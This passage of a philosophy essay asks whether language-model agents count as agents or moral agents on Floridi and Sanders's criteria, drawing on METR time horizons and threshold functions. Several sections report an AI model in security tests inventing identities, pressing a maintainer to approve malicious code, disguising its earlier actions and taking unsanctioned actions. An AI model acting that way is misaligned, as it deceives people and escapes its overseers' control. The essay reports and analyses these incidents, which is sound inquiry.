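A tool call is an external transition, because the system sends something to the mail server and gets something back. Saving a note is internal, since the memory file belongs to the system. Drawing a token is internal unless someone outside sees the token. If the tokens appear on Anna's screen as the model produces them, they are output, and the transitions are external. The same reasoning therefore changes from internal to external when Anna opens a window to read it. This is odd but matters little, because these agents do a great deal that nobody watches.

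### One reply, one project and the open box

An observer could look at a single reply, at a project that lasts several weeks, or at everything inside the assembly.

| Level | What one observes | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | a request and the finished answer | yes | loosely | no | no |
| Project | Anna's requests and complaints, and what happens to her mail over several weeks | yes | loosely | yes | yes |
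| Open box | the context, the memory file and the weights | yes | strictly | disputed | disputed |

Interactivity is the easiest criterion to meet. Anna's messages change what the agent does, and the agent changes her mailbox. The agent fails the criterion only at a rather unnatural level of abstraction, such as one that includes only the model's weights. The weights never change, so at that level the agent doesn't interact with anything, like Floridi's rock.

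Whether a system counts as autonomous depends on which of the two readings of autonomy one uses. The loose reading requires only that the observed input need not settle what happens next. A language-model agent qualifies once an observer sees that the same request can produce different answers. The strict reading requires internal transitions, which are changes of state with no input and no output. The matchbox machine MENACE and Anna's old filter both fail this test, but the language-model agent passes if the observer can see the context. It may produce several hundred tokens of reasoning between one tool result and the next, and each token changes its state. This would be true even if engineers turned off random sampling and made the model always choose the likeliest token.

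So looking inside the agent strengthens the case for calling it autonomous, whereas looking inside MENACE's matchboxes removed the case for calling it adaptable. This is still a weak form of autonomy, since a program that silently counts to a thousand after every keystroke also has it.

### New rules and new states

After Anna complains about the hospital's message and the agent saves a note about it, the agent keeps such messages because of her complaint. At the level of the project, her interaction has changed the agent's rule, just as a series of games seemed to change MENACE's.

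When we look inside the system, the note is only one more piece of text in its state. The same is true of the examples used for in-context learning. If a request includes three messages marked "keep" and three marked "bin", the model will usually sort a seventh following the same pattern, without any further training.

It helps to write down the two things that might count as the rule. One is *w*. The other is the agent's way of responding to a new message *x*, given the text *c* that is already in its context:

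q_c(a | x) = p_w(a | c, x)

Here *a* is an action such as deleting the message. Every exchange changes *c*, and therefore q_c, but *w* stays the same. So the agent adapts with every exchange if its rule is q_c, but never adapts while in use if its rule is *w*.

Floridi's verdict on MENACE supports *w*, because he treats whatever changes as part of the state. His remark that a system may store its transition rules within its state supports q_c. Anna's agent fits this remark better than MENACE did, since "never delete mail from the hospital" is a very literal example of a stored rule.

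This still leaves the combination lock, which ought not to count as adaptable. Anna's note applies to every future message from the hospital, while pressing 4 on the lock affects only the next step in a fixed sequence. The note also survives the end of the session. Both differences are matters of degree, and a passing remark mid-conversation falls somewhere between the lock and the note. But the differences seem enough to count an agent with a working memory as adaptable, even for someone who can read the file.

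A common argument against counting language-model agents as agents is that the model's weights are frozen. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, adopt Floridi and Sanders's criteria as the basis of agency and then deny that systems like ChatGPT meet them, partly because these systems cannot learn from experience as it happens. The weights do not learn this way, but an assembly with a memory, like the one Anna deals with, can change its behaviour in response to experience.

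Unfreezing the weights would not help either, if the verdict on MENACE is right. If a developer let the agent adjust *w* after every session, then with the box open, *w* would be part of the state and the unchanging learning procedure would be the rule, as with Anna's old filter at her brother's level. Anyone who thinks it matters that the weights are frozen must therefore reject the verdict on MENACE, and must then explain why numbers in one file can be a rule when sentences in another file cannot.

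Retraining occasionally gives a model new weights. Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, writes that language models "keep learning", so a silly answer he had obtained from one might already be out of date. The sociologist Carrigan (2023), in *The unintelligent agency of generative AI*, objects that this is a hugely expensive engineering exercise, which firms with billions of dollars at stake constantly monitor and direct, rather than a free-standing system that directs its own improvement.

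I think Carrigan has the stronger argument, although he arguably adds a condition, since Floridi's definition doesn't mention self-direction. Without some such condition, a thermostat would become adaptable whenever an electrician rewired it. Retraining shows that the *company* is adaptable, as a larger system that includes the model, the engineers and the records of use. Floridi and Sanders already accept that companies can be agents. The case for Anna's agent has to rest on its memory and context.

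### What a time horizon measures

Engineers who call an agent autonomous usually mean that it can do a lot of work before a person has to step in. The best-known figures on this come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and are easily mistaken for measurements of autonomy.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, *t*. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, of the form

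P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t))

where *a* and *b* are numbers that the fitting procedure chooses for each model. The 50% time horizon is the length of task at which this probability is one half, so that log t = a/b. The 80% horizon is the point where log t = (a − 1.39)/b, which is always shorter.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which tabulates METR's data as of October 2026, puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) at about 4.9 hours (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.4 hours). When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The new tasks also raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, though the model had not changed.

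By then the test was becoming too easy for the models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged set of tasks nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a further update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the models do worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

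Hours of human work are also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Naam argues more broadly, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that extrapolating from the benchmark badly overestimates the length of real research task an agent can complete. He bases this on what OpenAI and Google have disclosed about AI use within their companies.

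Even a perfect time horizon would not measure autonomy in Floridi and Sanders's sense, which depends on whether a system has internal transitions at a given level of abstraction. A model that fails every one of METR's tasks could have such transitions, and a pendulum clock runs for a week without help but has no time horizon. METR warns that the figure measures how difficult tasks are, not how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, so an agent with a five-hour horizon may work for forty minutes.

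The horizons also bear on the doubt about whether the assembly can stick to a task. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, warn that without a person in the loop small errors may pile up, so that a cake recipe carried out with 98% accuracy can end with egg shells in the mixture and the mixture in the fridge. A fifty-step task would succeed only about 36% of the time if each step independently had a 98% chance of success and no mistakes were corrected. But METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system where each repair exposes new problems, and an agent could hardly complete it without noticing what had gone wrong. This is decent evidence that the loop can correct itself, at least where the results are easy to check.

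### Goals of its own

Anna's agent easily meets Franklin and Graesser's definition, which allows an agent's agenda to come from a designer. It works over time, and what it deletes affects what it finds when it next lists her messages. A timer that wakes it every morning would answer the objection that it lies idle between sessions, like a payroll program. It also meets Wooldridge and Jennings's weak notion of agency more comfortably than the filter did, because it can write to other programs and to people, and it opens a doubtful message without anyone telling it to.

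Formosa and colleagues set a stricter standard for agency. They think the goal-directedness of current AI is "more apparent than real" because such systems optimise outcomes that people have specified in advance. Their example of basic agency is a bacterium, which keeps adjusting to its surroundings to survive.

But no bacterium chose survival as its goal. If a goal can belong to a creature that never chose it, then getting the goal from Anna does not settle whether it is the agent's own. Anna also asked only for the junk to be removed, so the agent had to work out what counts as junk, which messages to open and when to stop.

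Agents sometimes adopt intermediate goals that nobody wanted. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported after testing Anthropic's Mythos 5. While pursuing the goal of a cybersecurity test, the model looked up the people who maintained a piece of software, invented several identities, and tried to talk one maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie treats this as anecdotal evidence of *instrumental goals*, which nobody programmed but which help to reach a programmed goal. The testers still set the final goal, so the agent had aims of its own only in the sense that it chose the means, as most employees do in most of their work.

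Formosa and colleagues also have a stronger notion, *autonomous agency*, which language-model agents very probably lack. It requires a being to set and rank its own goals, choose from a decent range of worthwhile options and reflect critically on its values. They compare current systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes values on these systems that they cannot examine and revise. The comparison is good, but it counts against denying these systems basic agency, since a person whose upbringing left them unable to question their values is still an agent, though a less autonomous one than other people.

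### Beliefs and desires as a way of predicting

Under Dennett's test, a system is an agent if ascribing beliefs and desires to it predicts its behavior reliably and in detail, regardless of where its goals come from. Dennett calls this way of predicting the *intentional stance*, and contrasts it with predicting from physical laws or from what a designer meant the system to do.

Shoham's light switch is easier to describe as a mechanism than as an agent, but no mechanical description of a language model is simple enough to use. Barandiaran and Almendros estimate that GPT-3, a 2020 model, needs about 350 trillion operations to read an essay of 1,750 tokens and write a summary of 250. A person who took ten seconds per operation and worked 40 hours a week would need some 500 million years to do the sums by hand. Yet anyone can predict that Anna's agent will delete the pharmacy's advertisements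 by assuming that it wants to clear out junk and takes them for junk. Language-model agents therefore have a better claim to being agents, under Wooldridge and Jennings's rule of the simplest description, than anything that existed in the 1990s.

The predictions sometimes fail, partly because the agent is sensitive to wording, as Perrier and Bennett stress. A person who believes that the hospital's message matters will still believe it whether Anna writes "clear out" or "tidy up". If the agent treats the message differently depending on which verb she uses, ascribing that belief to it does not help much in predicting what it will do.

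METR has one relevant figure on how often this happens. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The outcome was therefore stable on about two-thirds of the tasks, which is far from random, though it doesn't show that the agent took the same route each time. The intentional stance predicts these agents' behavior well on ordinary requests and less well when somebody tries to confuse them. Since Dennett's criterion depends on how well the stance predicts behavior, language-model agents meet it to a considerable degree.

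Formosa and colleagues invoke Dennett when they call the goals of AI systems merely apparent. But his account doesn't seem to support them, because it holds that a system has beliefs and desires, in the only sense there is, if its behavior can be reliably predicted by attributing them to it. One can reject that account. Fourie cites the philosopher Christian List, who requires an agent to have internal states that encode how things are, others that encode how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. By List's criteria, whether a model is an agent depends partly on its internal states, about which there is less evidence. Perrier and Bennett maintain that nobody can yet reliably identify agency in a model's internal activity, as opposed to its output.

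Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are agents, but they concede that a philosopher who defines the mind by its processing of representations could comfortably accept them as agents. Such philosophers have in mind inferences like concluding from a forecast of rain that one should take an umbrella, which a language model can make. Barandiaran and Almendros object to this whole conception of the mind.

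### The bacterium's advantage

In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed a criterion that takes living things as the model. Barandiaran and Almendros restate its three conditions, which they treat as individually necessary and jointly sufficient:

- *individuality*: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so distinguishes itself from its environment;
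- *normativity*: this process gives the system norms, because some things help to keep it going and others threaten it;
- *interactional asymmetry*: the system regulates its exchanges with the environment according to those norms, which makes it the source of what it does.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from the water. Sugar is therefore good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever any observer thinks. It also changes its own movement to get more sugar. The last condition is needed because a system's needs can be served without the system acting, as when a nurse cares for a hospital patient.

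The process need not be chemical. Barandiaran and Almendros think that a person's habits also form a network that sustains itself through use. They think the norms of a philosopher who wants to write well, for example, come from preserving the identity of that network.

Barandiaran and Almendros find that language models fail the condition of individuality, because people build and maintain them and their own activity does not directly affect them. They also find that the models fail normativity, because nothing is at stake for them and the measure of error that shapes them in training comes from outside. Their verdict on asymmetry is mixed. The bare model only reacts to a prompt, but they allow that a system with memory, planning and tools can partly escape this by changing the conditions that guide its behavior.

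If one accepts the criterion, I think this verdict is right about Anna's agent, though some of the reasons apply only to a model without memory or tools. An agent with a memory file is affected by what it has done, and its notes influence which notes it writes next, which at least faintly resembles a habit. Barandiaran and Almendros also say that a model never realises its mistake unless someone prompts it to, but when a model runs in a loop with tools, an error message can prompt it. The reason that still applies is that the agent's mistakes don't harm it. If it cleared the wrong half of the mailbox, only Anna would be worse off.

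It is less clear whether this is a limit of the technology. An agent that had to earn the fee for its own computing, and that stopped for good when it could not pay, would be precarious, and some of its actions would keep it running. People would still make the chips and train the weights, but a bacterium does not make its own sugar either, and the condition requires only that a system "at least self-sustains". Such an agent might well go some way towards meeting the criterion without any change in the model. Barandiaran and Almendros describe the failure as one of core architecture, but this example suggests that it has as much to do with how people choose to run these systems.

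The harder question is why agency should require self-maintenance at all. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that an action differs from a mere event, as reaching for a bicycle differs from being blown towards it by the wind, and that Floridi's looser conception misses this difference. But one can draw the distinction without appealing to self-maintenance. When the agent opens a message, classes it as junk and deletes it, it does something that a failing disk losing the same message does not. Dennett's criterion captures this difference, because attributing beliefs and desires helps to predict the agent's deletion but not the disk's failure. Self-maintenance adds an account of whose good is at stake, which matters a great deal to whether a system can be harmed but less to whether it acted.

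### One agent or several

Perrier and Bennett's objection is about identity. They set four conditions that anything must meet to be called an agent: we can tell it apart from its surroundings, it remains the same thing during a session, it remains the same thing from one session to the next, and we can describe it without contradiction. These conditions are not sufficient, since a rock would meet them, but Perrier and Bennett think language-model agents have trouble meeting even these.

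Their best cases involve memory. Two agents may read from partly overlapping files. If Anna's agent and her brother's share a folder of notes, it is unclear whether they are two agents or one system. A single agent may also switch between files as the task requires. They also argue that memory is "just another form of context".

The last point is correct, but it is a weaker objection than it looks, because only the model is stateless. The assembly has a state, the pair (c, m). Barandiaran and Almendros compare the bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to remember what he is doing. They say that he uses the notes to regain the agency he lost. If so, notes supplied by a scaffold should also count to some extent toward the assembly's agency.

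The cases of overlapping and copied memories are more serious, especially for adaptability. An observer can see that an agent is interactive and autonomous within a single session without knowing whether it is the same agent as yesterday's. But adaptability requires a single agent whose rule changed. If Anna's agent behaves differently on Tuesday because somebody replaced its memory file with another, it may be better to say that she has a different agent.

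Perrier and Bennett respond to the objection that people and companies change too. They answer that a human being persists however others describe them, and that a company persists because stable legal practices keep track of it. The point about companies suggests a remedy, since an account, a protected memory file and a log of actions could give an agent an identity much as legal practice gives one to a company. Perrier and Bennett propose that developers measure how well an agent keeps its identity, before and during use, so they presumably think some agents can keep it to some degree. But they expect a trade-off, since making an agent more rigid also removes some of the flexibility that makes language models useful.

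### Agency without intelligence

Floridi considers the new systems agents but not intelligent. In the 2023 article he argues that language models process text with extraordinary success but have no understanding or cognitive ability, and concludes that agency has become separate from intelligence. One of his examples is a model that failed to name Laura's mother's only daughter. A 2023 mistake is poor evidence about the models of 2026, but his position doesn't depend on it. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of a later lecture, describes him as arguing that AI systems solve problems and shape outcomes without any understanding, intention or genuine reasoning.

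This is a claim about what agency does not require, and it fits the 2004 paper well, but it does less to show that a given system is an agent. The level of abstraction, which was central to the case of MENACE, is also less prominent now. According to Fourie, Floridi now contrasts a standard view, on which agency requires mental states that cause intentional action, with a non-standard view, on which agency forms a spectrum. Interactivity is enough for the simpler forms, while the more sophisticated ones involve autonomy and adaptability. On this graded view, a chatbot with no memory is already a simple agent, and whether notes count as rules affects only how far up the spectrum Anna's agent belongs.

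Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, rejects this approach. He regards talk of a language model's agency as a category mistake, because only people can undertake commitments, face challenges to them and bear the consequences when they fail. He argues that greater capability would make no difference, because the model lacks a position in a human practice, and no test of behaviour could detect that. He leaves open whether future institutions might give artificial systems such a position.

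If all agency required this, a bacterium would not be an agent either. Fenoglio and Barandiaran would then agree that language models are not agents but disagree about nearly everything else, so their agreement is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it may seem. Fenoglio's criterion is more plausible as an account of who can make a promise or be held responsible for one.

Fourie separates some of these questions by asking what type of agency a system has. He classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. He considers three of them conventional, including the legal agency of a company, and three contested. The remaining two, the legal and the moral agency of an individual non-human, are controversial, and an AI system would belong in this last group.

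Fourie defines legal agency as the ability of a legal person to create, change or extinguish rights and duties by acting. A newborn baby has legal personhood but hardly any legal agency. Because the law can confer this status without settling what goes on inside an entity, Fourie thinks one can ask whether an AI system should have it without assuming that the system is a moral agent. He doubts that any present technology is one.

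However, the typology has no place for an agent that is neither moral nor legal. A bacterium following sugar is such an agent on the enactive view. Anna's assistant, as she sees it over several weeks, is one on Floridi and Sanders's criteria. Calling the assistant an agent in this sense gives it no rights or duties, and does not settle whether deleting the hospital's message was a morally evil action or only an unfortunate one.

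## From agent to moral agent without a mind

For Floridi and Sanders, an agent is a moral agent if and only if it is capable of *morally qualifiable* action, meaning action that can cause moral good or evil. By this definition, if Anna's assistant is an agent, it is also a moral agent, because deleting a hospital's message can do harm. It doesn't need beliefs, feelings or free will, which is why Floridi and Sanders call this "mind-less morality" in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*.

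The condition does not settle whether an action was good or evil. Floridi and Sanders mean it to be neutral between people who judge actions by their outcomes and people who judge them by the intentions behind them. In their 2001 paper on artificial evil, they did define an evil action as one that "severely and unnecessarily" damages, or can damage, the welfare of whatever it affects. They preferred "damage" to "harm" because "harm" suggests a victim with a nervous system, and they wanted the definition to cover things without one. A missed scan may well be an evil by this definition, though a lost newsletter is not.

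Part of their motive is an imbalance they see in ethics. Environmental philosophers have spent decades expanding the class of moral patients to include animals and the natural world. The class of moral agents has hardly grown, though business ethicists now include companies, usually as collections of human beings. Floridi thinks individual people therefore carry more and more of the responsibility for everything that happens.

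### A killing and a cure

To show that artificial agents can be moral agents, Floridi and Sanders imagine an observer watching two figures, H and W, through a hospital's security camera. One is human and the other is artificial. The observer can also see how interactive, autonomous and adaptable each is. Both record facts about a patient's health, adjust the temperature of her room using old and new information, and revise their procedures according to which treatments have worked. Then H kills the patient and W cures her. Floridi and Sanders argue that an observer who can't tell which one is human should agree that both are moral agents.

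The letters probably stand for "human" and "webbot" (a program that works on the internet), which would make the human the killer, but the argument would work equally well if the webbot were the killer.

The argument's weakness is that failing to tell two things apart at some level of abstraction shows only that the level leaves out whatever distinguishes them. At the level of colour, SmartPaint may be indistinguishable from ordinary paint, but ordinary paint can't warn engineers about fractures. The example of H and W shows that a person and a machine could share three properties, but not that those properties are enough for moral agency. The phrase "flexible decisions" also makes W seem more like a moral agent, because readers may picture W weighing up treatments, which involves more than a change of state without direct response to interaction.

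Still, it is fair to ask anyone who denies that W is a moral agent which observable W lacks. Floridi and Sanders consider four candidates: goals, intentional states, freedom and responsibility.

### Goals, intentions and freedom

Goals are the easiest to deal with. W would still pass if we added goal-directed behaviour to the list of observables, since programs pursue goals and can revise them. This is more obvious now than in 2004, because a language-model agent clearing out junk mail will try one search after another until the junk is gone. Floridi and Sanders leave goals off the list anyway, to cover good and evil that groups and organisations bring about. That seems reasonable, since a market can crash without having a goal, even if every trader in it has one.

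A more serious objection is that W has no intentional states, such as a wish to cure the patient or an awareness of treating her. Floridi and Sanders call these "a nice but unnecessary condition" of moral agency. They argue mainly that nobody can look directly into another mind, so an analysis should rest on what one can observe. In their view, moral agency depends on whether an agent plays the "moral game", and whether it means to play becomes relevant only later, when we ask if it is responsible.

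This does not establish their conclusion, because a condition can be hard to check and still apply. A court cannot see premeditation, but it infers it from the evidence and treats a planned killing differently from an accident. Floridi and Sanders themselves appeal to intentional states when they discuss responsibility, where those states are no easier to access. They are right about the practical difficulty, though. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated replications of a security test, the model often went ahead with actions that it said, when asked directly, would harm real people. Inferring a model's intentions from its statements will therefore sometimes give the wrong answer.

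They also argue that a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, would still regard human beings as moral agents even if humans were zombies without goals, feelings or knowledge. But she could care about the effects of what the zombies did without calling them moral agents, just as she could care about the effects of a river without calling it one.

Floridi and Sanders's reply on freedom is the least convincing. They hold that artificial agents are already free in the sense of being nondeterministic, and that they pass the usual practical test because they could have acted differently had they chosen differently. But a fruit machine is also nondeterministic, at least for the person pulling the lever. It would also be strange if a language-model agent lost its freedom whenever an engineer turned off random sampling.

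The test about choosing differently helps only if something the system does counts as choosing. Anna's filter would have kept the hospital's message if the total score had been lower, but a thermostat would also have turned on the heating if the room had been colder. Philosophers who explain human freedom in this way usually mean choices made for reasons, and Johnson, who thinks that intending to act arises from freedom, would require even more. Floridi and Sanders would do better to drop the claim that these systems are free, because their condition requires only that an agent be the source of a harm, and an agent can be that without being free.

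### Dogs, children and Oedipus

Floridi and Sanders think that only the objection from responsibility has real strength. They concede that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a program, and Floridi remarks that nobody scolds an app. They distinguish blame that is *unfair*, because the agent lacked information or had no alternative, from blame that is *conceptually improper*, because its target could never deserve blame. According to the objection, blaming a program is conceptually improper, and anything that could not in principle stand trial is merely a cause, not a moral agent.

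They reply that this objection treats all moral assessment as assigning responsibility, which they call a "juridical fallacy". People often need to identify the source of a good or evil without asking who deserves blame. If a program keeps doing harm, engineers can rightly treat it as the source and rebuild it, which is no more a punishment than raising a river's banks to prevent a flood.

They give three cases in which, they think, there is a moral agent but no responsibility:

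- *Small children.* Good parents make moral judgements about what a child does well before the child is responsible for it.
- *Rescue dogs.* A trained dog finds a missing person and saves her life. People thank and reward the dog, but for the dog it was a game.
- *Oedipus.* He does everything he can to avoid killing his father and marrying his mother, and he ends up doing both. He is the only source of the evil but is not responsible for it. Floridi takes this tension to be the definition of the tragic.

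The example of Oedipus does little to answer the objection, which requires only that a moral agent be open to blame in principle. Oedipus meets that requirement because he is an adult who could stand trial, even though he has an excellent excuse on these two charges. Floridi and Sanders need an example of an agent that could never be responsible for anything.

Small children come closer, but they grow up, and much of the point of telling a three-year-old that hitting is wrong is to turn her into someone who can answer for what she does. Floridi and Sanders anticipate this reply, so their argument rests largely on the dog, which does good but will never be morally responsible. Other philosophers draw the opposite conclusion from the same animals. Delon (2024), in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, begins with children in a playground and dogs in a park, and suggests that they are agents but not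 moral agents, because responsibility can be attributed only to moral agents.

So the cases show that the source of something good or evil may deserve neither praise nor blame, which hardly anyone would deny, but not that the source is a moral agent. *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?* (Simoneau-Gilbert 2025) does argue that moral agency can exist without moral responsibility, as Floridi and Sanders need. But it approaches moral agency through capacities for knowledge and self-control, and treats it as having several dimensions and coming in degrees. On an account like this, a dog might have some of what makes a person a moral agent, but it would have it by virtue of its mind. The account gives a reason to separate moral agency from blame, but no reason to count an email filter as a moral agent.

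### More than the source of a harm

Under the definition, calling the filter a moral agent means more than calling it the source of a harm, even if nobody can blame it. A moral agent must also be interactive, autonomous and adaptable, which excludes the flooding river. It is less clear why these three properties should matter morally.

Suppose Anna's neighbour has an older filter whose programmer wrote a rule to delete every message containing the word "clinic". It deletes a message from the same hospital, and he misses his scan too. The harm is the same, but his filter is not adaptable, so only Anna's is a moral agent at the level of inputs and outputs.

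This difference is worth marking because the neighbour's case can be traced to a line of code and the person who wrote it, whereas nobody wrote the rule that Anna's filter was following. Besides the problem of many hands, Floridi and Sanders mention ready-made components of uncertain origin and software generated by other programs. They hope that naming the program as the source will stop people from insisting on finding a human culprit. The criteria therefore pick out, at least roughly, the harms for which a human author is unlikely to be found.

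But this is a reason to have some word for such systems, and "moral agent" may not be the best one. As an alternative to attributing moral agency to artefacts, Brey (2014) proposes the term *moral factor* for any component of a network of people and things that has moral implications. He thinks that even future robots capable of moral deliberation would probably lack important features of human agents. Both filters are moral factors, so the term doesn't distinguish Anna's from her neighbour's, but one could call hers an adaptive moral factor, which wouldn't suggest that it is something like a person.

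In *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026) go further than proposing a change of label. They distinguish behaviour, which has causes, from action, which also has reasons. Someone drinks a glass of milk because she believes it will quench her thirst, and her belief helps make the drinking an action. A program that screens job applicants may have serious moral consequences, but it processes data without any grasp of justice or harm, so what it does is only behaviour. They conclude that Floridi has extended moral agency to more things by making the term mean less, and that attributing agency to something without mental states is metaphorical. They still accept that artificial systems play a moral role.

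The charge that Floridi and Sanders thin out the meaning of moral terms is hard to dispute, because in one of their own examples "unethical" means little more than "faulty". They imagine a commercial computer game that runs on something like MENACE, the matchbox machine. They say the software "behaves unethically" if it still loses after a sufficient period of learning, because players who win too easily may stop buying the game.

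The claim that action requires mental states is a weaker criticism, because Floridi and Sanders reject that premise. It has also become harder to apply. We can explain why Anna's assistant deleted the hospital's message by citing what it took the message to be, which at least has the form of a reason. Whether it is one depends on whether predictive success is enough for having beliefs, as Dennett holds.

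Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri also object that moral agency should not depend on the chosen level of abstraction. This dependence is more troubling for moral agency than for agency. At the level of Anna's brother, who has read the scores, the filter is not a moral agent either and, strictly, is not accountable for the scan Anna missed. Floridi can say that the filter remains accountable at Anna's level, but people normally want their account of who or what did a harm to stay the same after they learn how it happened.

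### Thresholds and tolerances

So far the condition has sorted agents into moral agents and the rest. To say which moral agents are good, Floridi and Sanders use a *threshold function*. This function takes the values of all the observables at a level of abstraction and returns another value. People agree in advance on a limit for that value, called the *tolerance*. If *o(t)* stands for the observables at time *t*, *f* for the threshold function and τ for the tolerance, then an agent is morally good at that level if

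f(o(t)) ≤ τ at every time t

and it is evil if some action of its takes the value above τ. For the hospital thermostat, *f* is the distance between the patients' actual and desired well-being. If comfort and sleep each have a score out of ten, and a patient who should be at (9, 8) is at (7, 7), the distance is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2. The thermostat is good if the hospital has agreed on a tolerance of 3 and evil if it has agreed on 2.

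Floridi and Sanders suggest measuring an email filter by the percentage of messages it handles wrongly. Suppose Anna receives 400 messages in a month. Her filter deletes 2 genuine ones, including the hospital's, and lets 10 junk messages through.

f = 100 × (2 + 10) / 400 = 3%

The filter is good at a tolerance of 5% but evil at 2%. In 2001, Floridi and Sanders were stricter about actions, counting any wrongly filtered message as artificial evil. They were more lenient about agents, calling an agent evil overall only if most of its actions or intentional states were evil. Anna's filter handled 388 messages correctly, so it would have been far from evil by that standard. They already recognised that applying the standard requires deciding over what period to count.

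The percentage has the same problem. If the filter makes its first mistake on its tenth message, its error rate at that point is 10%. That exceeds a tolerance of 5%, so the definition, taken literally, means the filter cannot be good, however well it does afterwards. The definition needs a minimum number of messages, similar to the learning period allowed in the MENACE game.

A percentage also fits badly with the idea that a particular action violates the threshold. A filter with 20 errors in 400 messages has an error rate of exactly 5%. If it gets the next message wrong, its error rate rises to 21/401, or 5.2%, and it counts as evil. That last message might be a newsletter, even though one of the 20 tolerated errors was the hospital's message.

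The choice of function matters as much as the choice of tolerance. Another filter might let no junk through but delete 12 genuine messages, and it would have the same 3% as Anna's. Most people would much prefer hers. Suppose, then, that one counts a deleted genuine message as 20 times as bad as a piece of junk that gets through:

Anna's filter: 100 × (20 × 2 + 10) / 400 = 12.5

The other filter: 100 × (20 × 12 + 0) / 400 = 60

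This function distinguishes the two filters, but the method doesn't provide the number 20. Somebody has to judge how bad it is to lose a letter from a hospital compared with seeing an advertisement.

### Ten runs out of 122

Test results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, show how much depends on these choices. In the summer of 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other 2, both in one run.

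Let *f* be the percentage of runs with at least one unsanctioned action. The verdicts below use two tolerances chosen only for illustration.

| System | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | f | Tolerance 0% | Tolerance 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven models together | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | evil | good |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | evil | evil |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | evil | good |
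| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% | good | good |

Taken together, the agents are evil at a tolerance of zero and good at a tolerance of 10%. Pooling them hides the differences between the models, and it requires a reason to count seven models from different developers as one system. The result also changes if we count actions instead of runs, since 19 actions in 122 runs is about 16 per hundred runs, which is above 10%.

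The figures also depend on the test conditions. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' filters against dangerous behaviour, and did not specifically tell the agents not to exploit that access. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the task, wrongly, as unsolvable within its scope. In others, the agent had the right instructions and still took unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count for Mythos 5, nine runs out of 43, and adds that open internet access is no longer standard in these tests. The value of *f* might have been quite different with other settings, and AISI cautions that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

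The faulty prompts are a good test of the distinction between accountability and responsibility. An agent that wrongly believes it has no permitted way to finish a task has something like an excuse, so it might be unfair to blame it, if agents can be blamed at all. But it is still the source of what it did, and the run still counts towards *f*.

An action is unsanctioned if it goes beyond what the testers allowed. It need not be evil, since an agent could go beyond its instructions by warning a stranger about a flaw in his software. AISI found no evidence that the actions in its tests resulted in real-world harm. Under the 2001 definition, an action counts as evil if it could do severe and unnecessary damage, even if it did none, but one would have to check each of the 19 actions for this. A function that counts only unsanctioned runs measures whether agents stay within their instructions.

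### What it means that people set the tolerance

Floridi and Sanders say that a formula can in principle give a program's threshold function, but that people set the tolerance by ethical judgement. So a developer cannot turn an evil system into a good one just by announcing a higher tolerance, because others can criticise the judgement behind the number. The function and the observables can't settle that dispute. If Anna thinks 2% is the most she should have to put up with, and the company that sells the filter thinks 5% is fine, they can agree on every observable and still disagree about whether the filter is good.

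Floridi compares his standards to chess ratings, which put human and artificial players on one scale. He also finds that all but perhaps one of the 16 guidelines for ethical behaviour in the Association for Computing Machinery's 1992 code make sense for artificial agents. The first eight, he writes, might form part of the specification of any such agent. "Specification" seems the right word, because meeting a specification does not require judging whether it is the right one. This is true of the filter, and of a bridge that carries its rated load.

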